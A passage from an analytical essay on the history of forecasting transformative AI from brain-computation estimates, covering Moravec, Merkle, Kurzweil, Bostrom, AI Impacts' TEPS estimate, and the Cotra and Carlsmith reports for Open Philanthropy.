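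But the first factor has to be reasonably high. Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling up GPT-3 would make it low. Karnofsky, however, thought a design not too far from GPT-3's was a strong contender, given decades to work out the rest. Kosoy added that a bound depends on which biological quantity one picks. If Yudkowsky described Moravec's threshold correctly, the computation needed to run one brain has already failed as an upper bound.

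Karnofsky gave his own probabilities, along with the range outside which he would struggle to see where somebody was coming from:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra projected that by 2060 a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation for a single attempt. Researchers would also have had forty years to deal with other obstacles. Karnofsky said he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

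A bound can support the lower ends of his ranges but not the upper ends, because knowing what one path requires doesn't rule out another that requires less. To keep the chance by 2036 under 50%, he had to add that fifteen years might not be long enough to assemble the training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon.

### How people used the median

Cotra considered the bounding interpretation in her report, writing that if the path she modeled was possible at all, her probabilities should be too low. After weighing this against distortions in the other direction, she chose to treat the output as "a rough central estimate for when TAI [transformative AI] will be developed." She expected it to overstate the probability for near years such as 2025 and understate it for distant years such as 2075.

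In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra called the date when training becomes affordable a proxy, "something concrete that we can get a median for". AI might come sooner or later than that, but she thought this added less uncertainty than the model already contained, since her estimates of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

So the published median was a forecast, though heavily qualified, and readers treated it as one. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reported the findings as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

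Open Philanthropy's decisions relied less on the median. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether transformative AI was plausible within ten to twenty years, with a probability in the tens of percent. If she had found no plausible case for it in the next thirty years, the organisation would have cared more about slow work such as teaching high school students. A minimum probability was enough for that decision, which fits Karnofsky's account.

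Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who defended the report under Yudkowsky's essay, replaced all six of Cotra's anchors with his own probabilities for how much computation AI would need. He kept her projections of price, spending and algorithms, but gave up most of the support that the forecast was supposed to get from biology.

### What would count against this view

Shulman's argument would look weaker if AI kept improving at the same pace after the growth in computation had slowed, or if groups with modest computers regularly overtook groups with huge ones. Karnofsky's bound would fail if large models stopped improving well short of transformative AI. It would also weaken if computing prices stopped falling or spending stopped growing, and the training runs remained unaffordable.

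Early arrival wouldn't contradict the bound. If transformative AI came in 2030, it would still have come by 2060. But Cotra's median would have been 22 years too late, and Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036 would look too low.

If AI arrives by 2030, that would also count against the claim that Cotra improved on her predecessors. She told Filan that the older forecasts, which tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, were too early because they underestimated the computation needed for training, and she regarded her estimate of it as the report's main addition. In that case, she would have been right that they left something out, but her correction would have made the forecast worse.

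## What Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom calculated and predicted

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom each predicted when a computer would match the brain's operations per second, and each also had a view on when a machine would match a person. Cotra's range for the older forecasts, 2010 to 2030, fits their hardware dates fairly well, but it doesn't fit Moravec's later dates for capable machines, which he expected around 2040. Much of the argument over whether the early forecasts failed comes from people treating a hardware date as a prediction of when AI would arrive.

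### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, light-sensitive cells send signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in brightness in one patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement). The retina does this about ten times a second.

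A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied by that ratio:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

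Moravec's retina figure draws on his own experience of how many instructions a vision program needs. The second step is much less secure, because it assumes that the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec's estimate would have been a hundred times lower if he had scaled by neuron count instead of volume. He gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would have led to 10^12 instructions a second instead of 10^14. Scaling by volume gives each brain neuron 1,000 instructions a second, a hundred times as many as each retinal neuron. Moravec's reason was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger. But size is an uncertain guide to computing power, since some of the extra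 volume is wiring that carries signals.

The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* also raised the point about wiring, and added that the retina is probably highly optimised for its job. It treated Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and put the true requirement between 10^13 and 10^14. It also objected that the retina doesn't learn, but that seems to argue for a higher figure. If learning takes a lot of computing, an estimate based on tissue that never learns will be too low for the brain.

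Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron was meant for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Such programs existed for the retina, but for most of the brain, somebody would first have to find out what each group does. Moravec didn't claim that 1,000 instructions a second could simulate an individual neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time.

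### How the estimate grew

Moravec changed his estimate and his date several times. The table combines his recollections from 2004 with what he wrote earlier.

| When | Brain estimate | Basis | Computer he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 operations a second | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | 4 × 10^13 bits a second | Neurons changing state | $1 million worth of processors | About 1988 |
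| End of the 1970s | No new figure | None | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10 million supercomputer; a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 instructions a second | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The 1978 figure uses a different unit from the others, so it looks out of line with them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) compared the nervous system in two ways with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

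Moravec based one comparison on vision. He assumed that the part of the brain that handles vision is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, so it can perform a thousand operations on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million points. A PDP-10 computer took at least 160 seconds per operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of about 100,000, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every image.

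The other comparison covered the whole nervous system. Moravec supposed that 40 billion neurons could each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which comes to 4 × 10^13 bits a second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10's maximum was about 10^7 bits a second. He described the brain as about a million times as powerful, although his numbers give a ratio of about four million.

A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, so a million PDP-10s would carry out about 10^12. Moravec remembered this figure in 2004, and the conversion probably explains why it is so much lower than the figure in the essay.

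Moravec's estimate rose from 10^12 to 10^13 mainly because he changed his method. He stopped counting how often neurons could switch and started estimating how much computing it takes to do what one piece of tissue does. He had better evidence for the new method because he could measure real robot vision programs.

Moravec's estimate rose from 10^13 operations a second in 1988 to 10^14 in 1998 because he changed how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He put the retina at 10^9 operations a second both times, but scaled by volume instead of the number of neurons in 1998. The larger size of brain neurons gave him a reason for the change, but size doesn't measure how much a neuron computes. It is also unclear how he counted neurons in 1988, since his 1998 figures would have given a tenth of the 1988 estimate.

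Moravec's estimate rose tenfold between the two books, but his date for a $1,000 computer hardly moved. At the old rate of one doubling every eighteen months, the increase would have added five years. Moravec's newer price data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than before, which roughly offset the delay.

The much larger shift came between 1978 and 1988, when his date went from about 1988 for $1 million to 2030 for $1,000. His figures allow a rough breakdown:

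- **Budget:** a thousandfold smaller budget takes ten more doublings, or 15 years at eighteen months each.
- **Starting price:** in 1978 he thought $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, if he bought parts in bulk. He later dated a $1,000 computer with 1 MIPS to 1990, about 12 years afterwards.
- **Price trend:** he had expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years. At eighteen months a doubling, it takes 15, which adds five.
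- **Brain estimate:** a tenfold increase adds five.

Together these add 37 years, only five of which come from the brain estimate, and give a date of 2025. That is close enough to 2030 for such a crude calculation.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec say that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Alexander uses the same date in *Biological Anchors*.

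Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread the book. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano quoted the passage he took to be the source, which is about hardware. In it Moravec says a humanlike computer needs 10 trillion operations a second. If computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

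In his 2004 summary of the book, Moravec instead predicted a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions are compatible because the price in the quoted passage falls by a factor of 10,000 in about twenty years, and at that rate a $10,000 machine would arrive about five years before a $1,000 one.

Another commenter pointed to page 68, where Moravec writes of "Human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028, and read this as a date for intelligent machines, not only for the hardware. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and disagreed. He concluded that Moravec meant a personal computer with human-equivalent power. He also found a passage on page 70 where Moravec predicts that the robot working alongside people in half a century will reason astonishingly better than a person, but perceive and move only roughly as well.

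According to a catalogue description of *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec believes that machines will reach human equivalence within forty years. This supports the broader reading of page 68, but Moravec may not have written the description, and "human equivalence" could have either meaning.

Neither side quoted a passage that puts strong AI in 2010. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after watching ten years go by. That can't explain the 2030 date, which was already in the 1988 book.

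Yudkowsky could still argue that 2010 follows from Moravec's reasoning. If enough computing power makes human-level AI fairly easy to build, somebody should build it on the first supercomputer that is powerful enough. Moravec gave his fullest answer in 1998. From 1960 to 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell and more research groups had to share it, so each group bought cheaper machines. Moravec expected researchers to make progress when ordinary computers became powerful enough, regardless of what computers the weapons laboratories had.

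His other dates from the 1990s are later still. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a 1995 talk, he imagined four generations of robots, beginning in 2000 and each lasting about a decade, and expected them to surpass humanity in about fifty years. In *Rise of the Robots*, a *Scientific American* article, he expected robots with some of a lizard's mental abilities by 2010. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities in 2040.

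So 2010 was Moravec's date for a supercomputer, and he probably expected human-level machines between 2028 and about 2040. This makes his forecast look better. In 2026, Alexander described a range of opinion from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A date of 2010 is well before that range, but 2028 and 2038 fall within it and have not yet arrived.

Yudkowsky's criticism applies much better to what Moravec wrote in the 1970s. In his 1978 essay, Moravec argued that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but that machines were too slow to run them. He thought $1 million would buy enough processing power in about ten years, "putting human equivalence within reach". That forecast, which failed, is close to the one Yudkowsky attributes to the 1988 book, but with an earlier date.

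### Merkle's energy limit

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to find an upper limit on the brain's computing power by estimating how many signals it has the energy to send. He began with a nerve fibre wrapped in an insulating sheath that has a gap about every millimetre. A nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap.

Each jump discharges a tiny amount of stored electricity, which the cell must then restore. If C is the capacitance of one gap and the stretch of fibre next to it, and V is the change in voltage, then:

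energy per jump = ½ × C × V² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle allowed 10 of them for useful signalling, so the brain can afford:

10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps a second

To compare this with other estimates, Merkle had to convert jumps into operations at synapses, the connections between neurons. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre, which makes one jump equal to about one synapse operation.

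This conversion is the weakest part of Merkle's argument. It counts the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but nerve fibres also branch and reach many neurons at once. If a single impulse sets off many synapses in each millimetre, the brain can perform more synapse operations than his limit allows.

Merkle also made two estimates that don't use energy. In the first, he multiplied about 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16 operations a second. The second was his own version of the retina calculation, with 100 additions for each of a million fibres, repeated 100 times a second. This gives 10^10 operations a second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. He put the brain at 100 to 10,000 times the retina's size, so his estimate for the whole brain ranged from 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second.

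Merkle wrote that this estimate agreed well with *Mind Children*. The agreement is weak evidence because another estimate could easily fall within a range that spans a factor of a hundred. Merkle also didn't work independently of Moravec, since he cited the book's retina calculation and thanked Moravec for comments. He concluded from all three approaches that the brain's raw computing power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

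### Kurzweil's count and dates

Kurzweil counted connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he assumed 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

The 200 is high for an average, since it is about the maximum for a typical neuron. On the other hand, Kurzweil's 1,000 connections per neuron is lower than Bostrom's 5,000. The three synapse counts use quite different inputs:

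| Author | Synapses in the brain | Signals a second at each | Further factor | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | None | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits per signal | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | None | 2 × 10^16 |

Merkle's and Kurzweil's totals differ by only a factor of two, but their figures differ by a factor of ten for the number of synapses and by a factor of twenty for how often each is active. Their errors may partly cancel. The closeness of the two totals is weak evidence that either is accurate.

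In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gave more weight to estimates like Moravec's, which scale up to the whole brain from a part whose function researchers can reproduce. These ranged from roughly 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second, and he used 10^16 in his forecasts to be conservative. He suggested 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind in detail.

Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and software. In the passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020. He expected people to have largely mastered the software for intelligence by 2029, when an average personal computer would have the processing power of 1,000 brains. He dated the singularity, a profound change in human capability, to 2045, when the new machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in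 2005. The singularity date therefore depends on how long the trend continues after a computer matches one brain.

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but their hardware dates are close because Kurzweil expected computing prices to fall faster.

### Bostrom's lower and upper figures

Bostrom used Moravec's figure and his own synapse-based estimate as the two ends of a range. For his estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down to 10^17. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but could be much lower.

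He used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end. He thought human-level AI would probably need at least that much, although he accepted that very advanced optimisation might reduce it. The Foresight Institute's writer treated the same number as an upper bound.

Bostrom's argument about the retina also suggests that 10^14 could be too high. He saw no reason to expect more redundancy in the retina than in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If anything, he expected less, because detecting edges is a basic task that evolution has probably optimised more thoroughly. If the cortex is more redundant, scaling up from the retina will overestimate how much useful computing the cortex does.

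The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Starting from there, Bostrom worked out when supercomputers would reach each figure:

| Brain estimate | If computing power doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

He allowed up to another ten years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful. He expected processing speed to be a tighter limit than memory, because a synapse passes about 100 signals a second and probably stores about one byte.

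### Why counting synapses gives a bigger number

Bostrom's upper figure works out to about a million operations per second for each neuron, and Moravec's to a thousand. They differ because Bostrom counts every signal at the synapses, whether or not it affects what the brain does, while Moravec counts only the instructions a program needs to produce the same result.

Brains seem to use many signals to do one job. Bostrom notes that large groups of neurons often have to fire together, because background noise would drown out a single one. Suppose 100 neurons fire together to carry one message, and each has 5,000 synapses and fires 100 times a second. Counting each signal at a synapse as one operation gives 50 million operations a second for the group. A program could store the message as a single number and send it to 5,000 places 100 times a second, which takes 500,000 operations a second.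 That is only 100 times fewer, but a program that reproduces a larger group with a few instructions could reduce the count much further.

Matching the function can also give too low an answer. Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, so his estimate leaves out any other useful work the retina does. The risk is greater for the cortex, because researchers in 1998 didn't know enough about it to write an equally efficient substitute. Bostrom thought that engineers who could simulate idealised neurons and connect them properly would soon learn to replace whole groups of neurons with something that needed less computation. But he noted that if they had to build a whole brain before they could design these replacements, the reduction would come only after the first human-level AI. The first machine would then need something closer to his upper figure.

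An estimate based on counting synapses can still be too low if the details inside each neuron matter. Bostrom considered tracking signals to the nearest millisecond, which would multiply his figure by ten, but he thought his other inputs were high enough to make up for it. In a 2005 postscript he discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate part of the cortex with realistic neurons. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times his upper figure.

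Anders Sandberg and Bostrom made more detailed estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report on what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. They estimated that the computing required rises with the level of detail, from about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^18 for individual spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of their parts, and about 10^43 for single molecules.

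The range is so wide because it was estimated for a different purpose. Copying a particular person's brain may require reproducing details that have nothing to do with intelligence in general, whereas a machine that only has to do what a brain does can leave out anything that doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, later distinguished these approaches as the "mechanistic" and "functional" methods.

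### How the hardware dates turned out

Supercomputers reached 10^13 operations a second before 2010, as Moravec had predicted. Yudkowsky dated the first such machine to 2008, which seems to be several years too late. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine of that speed for $85 million, to be installed in 2000. Moravec said that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s. He also described a system that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. It met his condition of a $10 million machine before 2010 years early.

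Supercomputers also reached Bostrom's lower figure when he had predicted. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, within his window of 2004 to 2008. Supercomputers passed his upper figure within its window too. By 2023 the fastest, Frontier in Tennessee, could do about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 17 times his upper figure.

The forecasts for $1,000 computers did less well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 (about $900 in 1998 money), does roughly 8 × 10^13 ordinary floating-point operations a second. That is close to Moravec's forecast of 10^14 for the 2020s, if one ignores the rest of the computer. But he also expected a brain-like machine to need 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The card has about 24,000 megabytes, some 4,000 times too little.

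Kurzweil's prediction missed by much more. The same card is about 250 times slower than his 1999 estimate for the brain. It can do simpler, less precise calculations several times faster, but even that speed is below his estimate.

### Whether hardware would be enough

Moravec came closest to treating hardware as sufficient, especially in the 1970s. Even then he expected some work on software, and he described the growing computer as a platform on which people could evolve the algorithms. But he thought this work would go quickly once researchers could try methods that were too slow for existing machines.

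Moravec kept much of this view in the 1990s. In the summary of his 1998 book chapter, he wrote that the growth of computing power "paced" the arrival of intelligent machines. In 2000 he argued that robots could develop in small steps, as animals had, without any great theories or insights. But he also thought that robots with about a monkey's computing power would need simulations of the physical and social world, which would take thousands of programmers to build.

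His predictions left time for this work. In 1998 he expected cheap hardware in the 2020s and thought machines would match people at everything, including movement and social interaction, by about 2048. If the hardware arrived in 2020, the work could take up to 28 years.

Merkle called software "a major challenge" and gave no date for it. Kurzweil allowed about nine years between hardware and software, and he expected researchers to spend those years studying the brain.

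Bostrom separated hardware from software most clearly. He thought a machine could learn as a child does, given enough computing power, suitable learning rules, a good initial structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. The initial structure was harder, because neuroscientists didn't know how much of a newborn brain's structure comes from its genes. Bostrom thought it might be fairly little. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, the part of the brain that normally handles hearing became sensitive to visual features after researchers redirected its inputs. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

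Bostrom used hardware mainly to explain why earlier AI had failed. Computers in the 1970s had about as much power as an insect's nervous system, so he thought human-level AI was impossible then, however good the programs were. Powerful computers would remove that obstacle but wouldn't guarantee success. In 2008, when supercomputers had already passed Moravec's estimate, Bostrom added that he had seen no major breakthrough in general AI and gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

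## How the brain estimate reached Open Philanthropy

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that AI Impacts published in July 2015 and last updated in 2019, lists published estimates of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. They range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that difference of sixteen orders of magnitude moves a forecast date by about eighty years, so anyone at Open Philanthropy who wanted to use a brain estimate had to decide which ones to believe.

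This page wouldn't have helped them much. It collects other people's figures, including a table from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report that lists earlier estimates, such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's. AI Impacts hadn't reviewed the estimates in the table and thought some of them didn't look credible even on the surface.

### Counting messages instead of operations

*Brain performance in TEPS*, from May 2015, gives AI Impacts' own estimate of how many messages pass between neurons each second. This measure was meant to avoid several problems with counting operations.

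Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its calculations, so it's unclear what should count as one operation. Messages are easier to count, because most long-distance communication in the brain consists of spikes, electrical pulses that travel from neuron to neuron. FLOP/s also leaves out moving data within a computer, which often limits large machines more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts suspected that communication limits the brain too, since it estimated that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy.

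Another worry was that chips designed specially for AI could make arithmetic much cheaper than the prices of ordinary computers suggest, in which case a forecast based on those prices would give too late a date. AI Impacts expected custom hardware to speed up communication less than arithmetic, although it hadn't investigated this.

TEPS comes from a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a huge random network of points and links, picks a starting point, visits all its neighbours, then visits all of theirs, and so on. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't run the test, but one can treat neurons as points and synapses as links, and ask how many synapses carry a signal each second. The calculation goes as follows:

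1. **Count the synapses.** AI Impacts used 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14.

2. **Estimate how often each one carries a signal.** It used 0.1 to 2 times a second, the average rate at which neurons fire. This assumes that fast neurons and slow neurons have about the same number of synapses.

3. **Multiply.** The low end is 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS, and the high end is 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

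4. **Find the price.** A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour. The brain's 18,000 to 640,000 billion would therefore cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

5. **Extend the price trend.** AI Impacts guessed that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years. To bring the cost down to $100 an hour, the price had to fall by a factor of between 47 and 1,700, which takes 4 × log10(47) ≈ 7 years to 4 × log10(1,700) ≈ 13 years.

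This gives a date between about 2022 and 2028 for hardware that costs as much as a well-paid person. The dates are early partly because the threshold of $100 an hour is over 600 times the hourly cost that Grace calculated for Moravec's $1,000 machine.

The fastest computer on the test in late 2014, an American government machine called Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That was within the range estimated for the brain, and at most about thirty times below the top of it. However, the test's networks have an average of 32 links per point, while the brain has several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts argued that this difference should matter little, because search time depends mostly on the total number of links.

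AI Impacts described its estimate as a relatively independent complement to those of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom, but it was only partly independent, because Kurzweil's 1999 estimate also counted signals at synapses. If neuroscientists had badly miscounted synapses, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction. AI Impacts used two or three times as many synapses as Kurzweil and a better firing rate, which was between 100 and 2,000 times lower. It also added a real computer benchmark to compare the result with.

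The FLOPS page also converts TEPS into FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, the typical machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This amounts to about 530 FLOP for every signal at a synapse. The ratio reflects how engineers balance TEPS and FLOP/s in supercomputers, and AI Impacts said it hadn't investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

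### Who knew whom

Grace (2015) announced the TEPS estimate under her own name in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. The longer write-up doesn't name its authors, but a footnote refers to one of them as "he", so she had at least one co-author. Christiano, who helped found AI Impacts, is an obvious candidate. According to a profile of Grace by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the estimate was meant to help judge when hardware could do what the brain does "given the right software".

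Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, so people there knew of the project, but the grants don't show that anyone reused its numbers. The best evidence of reuse is the study of the brain that Open Philanthropy published in September 2020.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In it he thanks AI Impacts for sharing unpublished research on how brains compare with computers, and Grace and Shulman for comments. He interviewed Sandberg and Hanson, who had questioned Moravec in 1998. Carlsmith lists Christiano as a technical adviser and cites his opinion throughout the report. Christiano also assisted Cotra, so he is a personal link between AI Impacts and both Open Philanthropy reports.

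Luke Muehlhauser, who had reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, also commented on the study. Since he, Grace and Shulman were among its readers, Open Philanthropy very likely knew how earlier forecasters had used brain estimates when it began using them itself.

But Carlsmith says the project emerged from arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Cotra likewise traces her report to discussions with Amodei and Christiano. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that a huge amount of his thinking about AI came most directly from Shulman, Amodei and Christiano. He also called the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential, which is evidence against placing the critics and the forecasters in separate traditions.

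The brain estimate could have reached Open Philanthropy from Moravec and Kurzweil through AI Impacts, or Amodei could have suggested the idea and Carlsmith could have worked out the numbers himself. The only way to tell is to look at how Carlsmith arrived at each number.

### What would be enough

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. That number is certainly enough, but a cleverer builder might use fewer.

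He also avoided asking which computer is "equivalent" to a brain, because he thought the question needed clarifying first. Moravec and Kurzweil had used "equivalent" more freely.

Carlsmith considered four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** work out how much computing it takes to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- **Functional:** find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scale up.
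- **Limit:** use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to find a ceiling.
- **Communication:** measure how much information the brain moves around, and infer how much it computes.

He put most weight on the mechanistic method, which produced his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Building up from synapses

The mechanistic calculation starts the same way as the TEPS calculation. Carlsmith used a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The firing rate is the clearest case of a number passing from AI Impacts to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted AI Impacts' best guess of 0.1 to 2 signals a second, said it sounded reasonable, and narrowed it to 0.1 to 1.

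In estimating how often neurons fire, Carlsmith gave most weight to research on how much energy a spike uses. By one estimate he cites, neurons firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 times a second they would use more than the whole body. Bostrom's 100 signals a second and Kurzweil's 200 are therefore far too high as averages. If Kurzweil had used Carlsmith's firing rate and kept his other numbers, his estimate would have been 10^13 to 10^14 instead of 2 × 10^16.

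Carlsmith then needed to know how much computing one signal requires. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Amodei suggested this model. For a high figure Carlsmith used 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades, with some left over for whatever he might have missed. The result is:

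low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

A neuron also has to "decide" when to fire, given the signals it receives. There are thousands of times more synapses than neurons, so one might expect this to cost little. But Carlsmith counted computation at a synapse only when a signal arrived, whereas a simulated neuron may have to update its state a thousand times a second or more. The cost depends heavily on how detailed the model is:

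| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind AI networks use | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | About 10^4 | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles | About 10^6 | About 10^17 |
| Deep neural network that imitates a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

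He thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than necessary, and based his high figure on it. He estimated that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, added at most another 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. He expected slower or less precise processes, such as chemicals that spread among groups of cells, to add little.

The ranges for synapses, firing and learning match, but Carlsmith did not calculate them independently. He calls his low and high figures "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from 1 FLOP per signal and then checked how much a margin of 10 or 100 would cover.

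### The neuron that needs a network

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the range. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network of seven layers, but a network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model. The extra complexity seems to come from the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals.

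If every neuron in the brain needed that much computation, the total would be about two million times Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15. With a doubling every two years, this would delay affordable hardware by about 42 years.

He had several reasons for doubt. A smaller network might do the same job, as the researchers themselves suspected. They demanded very precise predictions of voltage and spikes, which may be more precise than the brain's work requires. The result also came from a single study that no journal had yet published.

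Amodei offered a more general argument that dendrites can't add much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies one more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. Now suppose the dendrites form ten branches, and each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP operation before passing the result on. This neuron can do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these complicated operations than there are inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

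Carlsmith noticed that the argument doesn't fit his calculation very well. It compares the computation needed for the branches with the computation needed to handle every input at every moment. His estimate counts computation for an input only when a signal arrives, perhaps once a second. If the branches need updating every millisecond, they could still multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. He thought such frequent updates might be avoidable, but he didn't show that they were.

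The whole estimate also depends heavily on counting only the signals that arrive at each synapse. If a simulation instead had to update each synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrived, it would need 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith says that the choice to count signals is "doing a lot of work".

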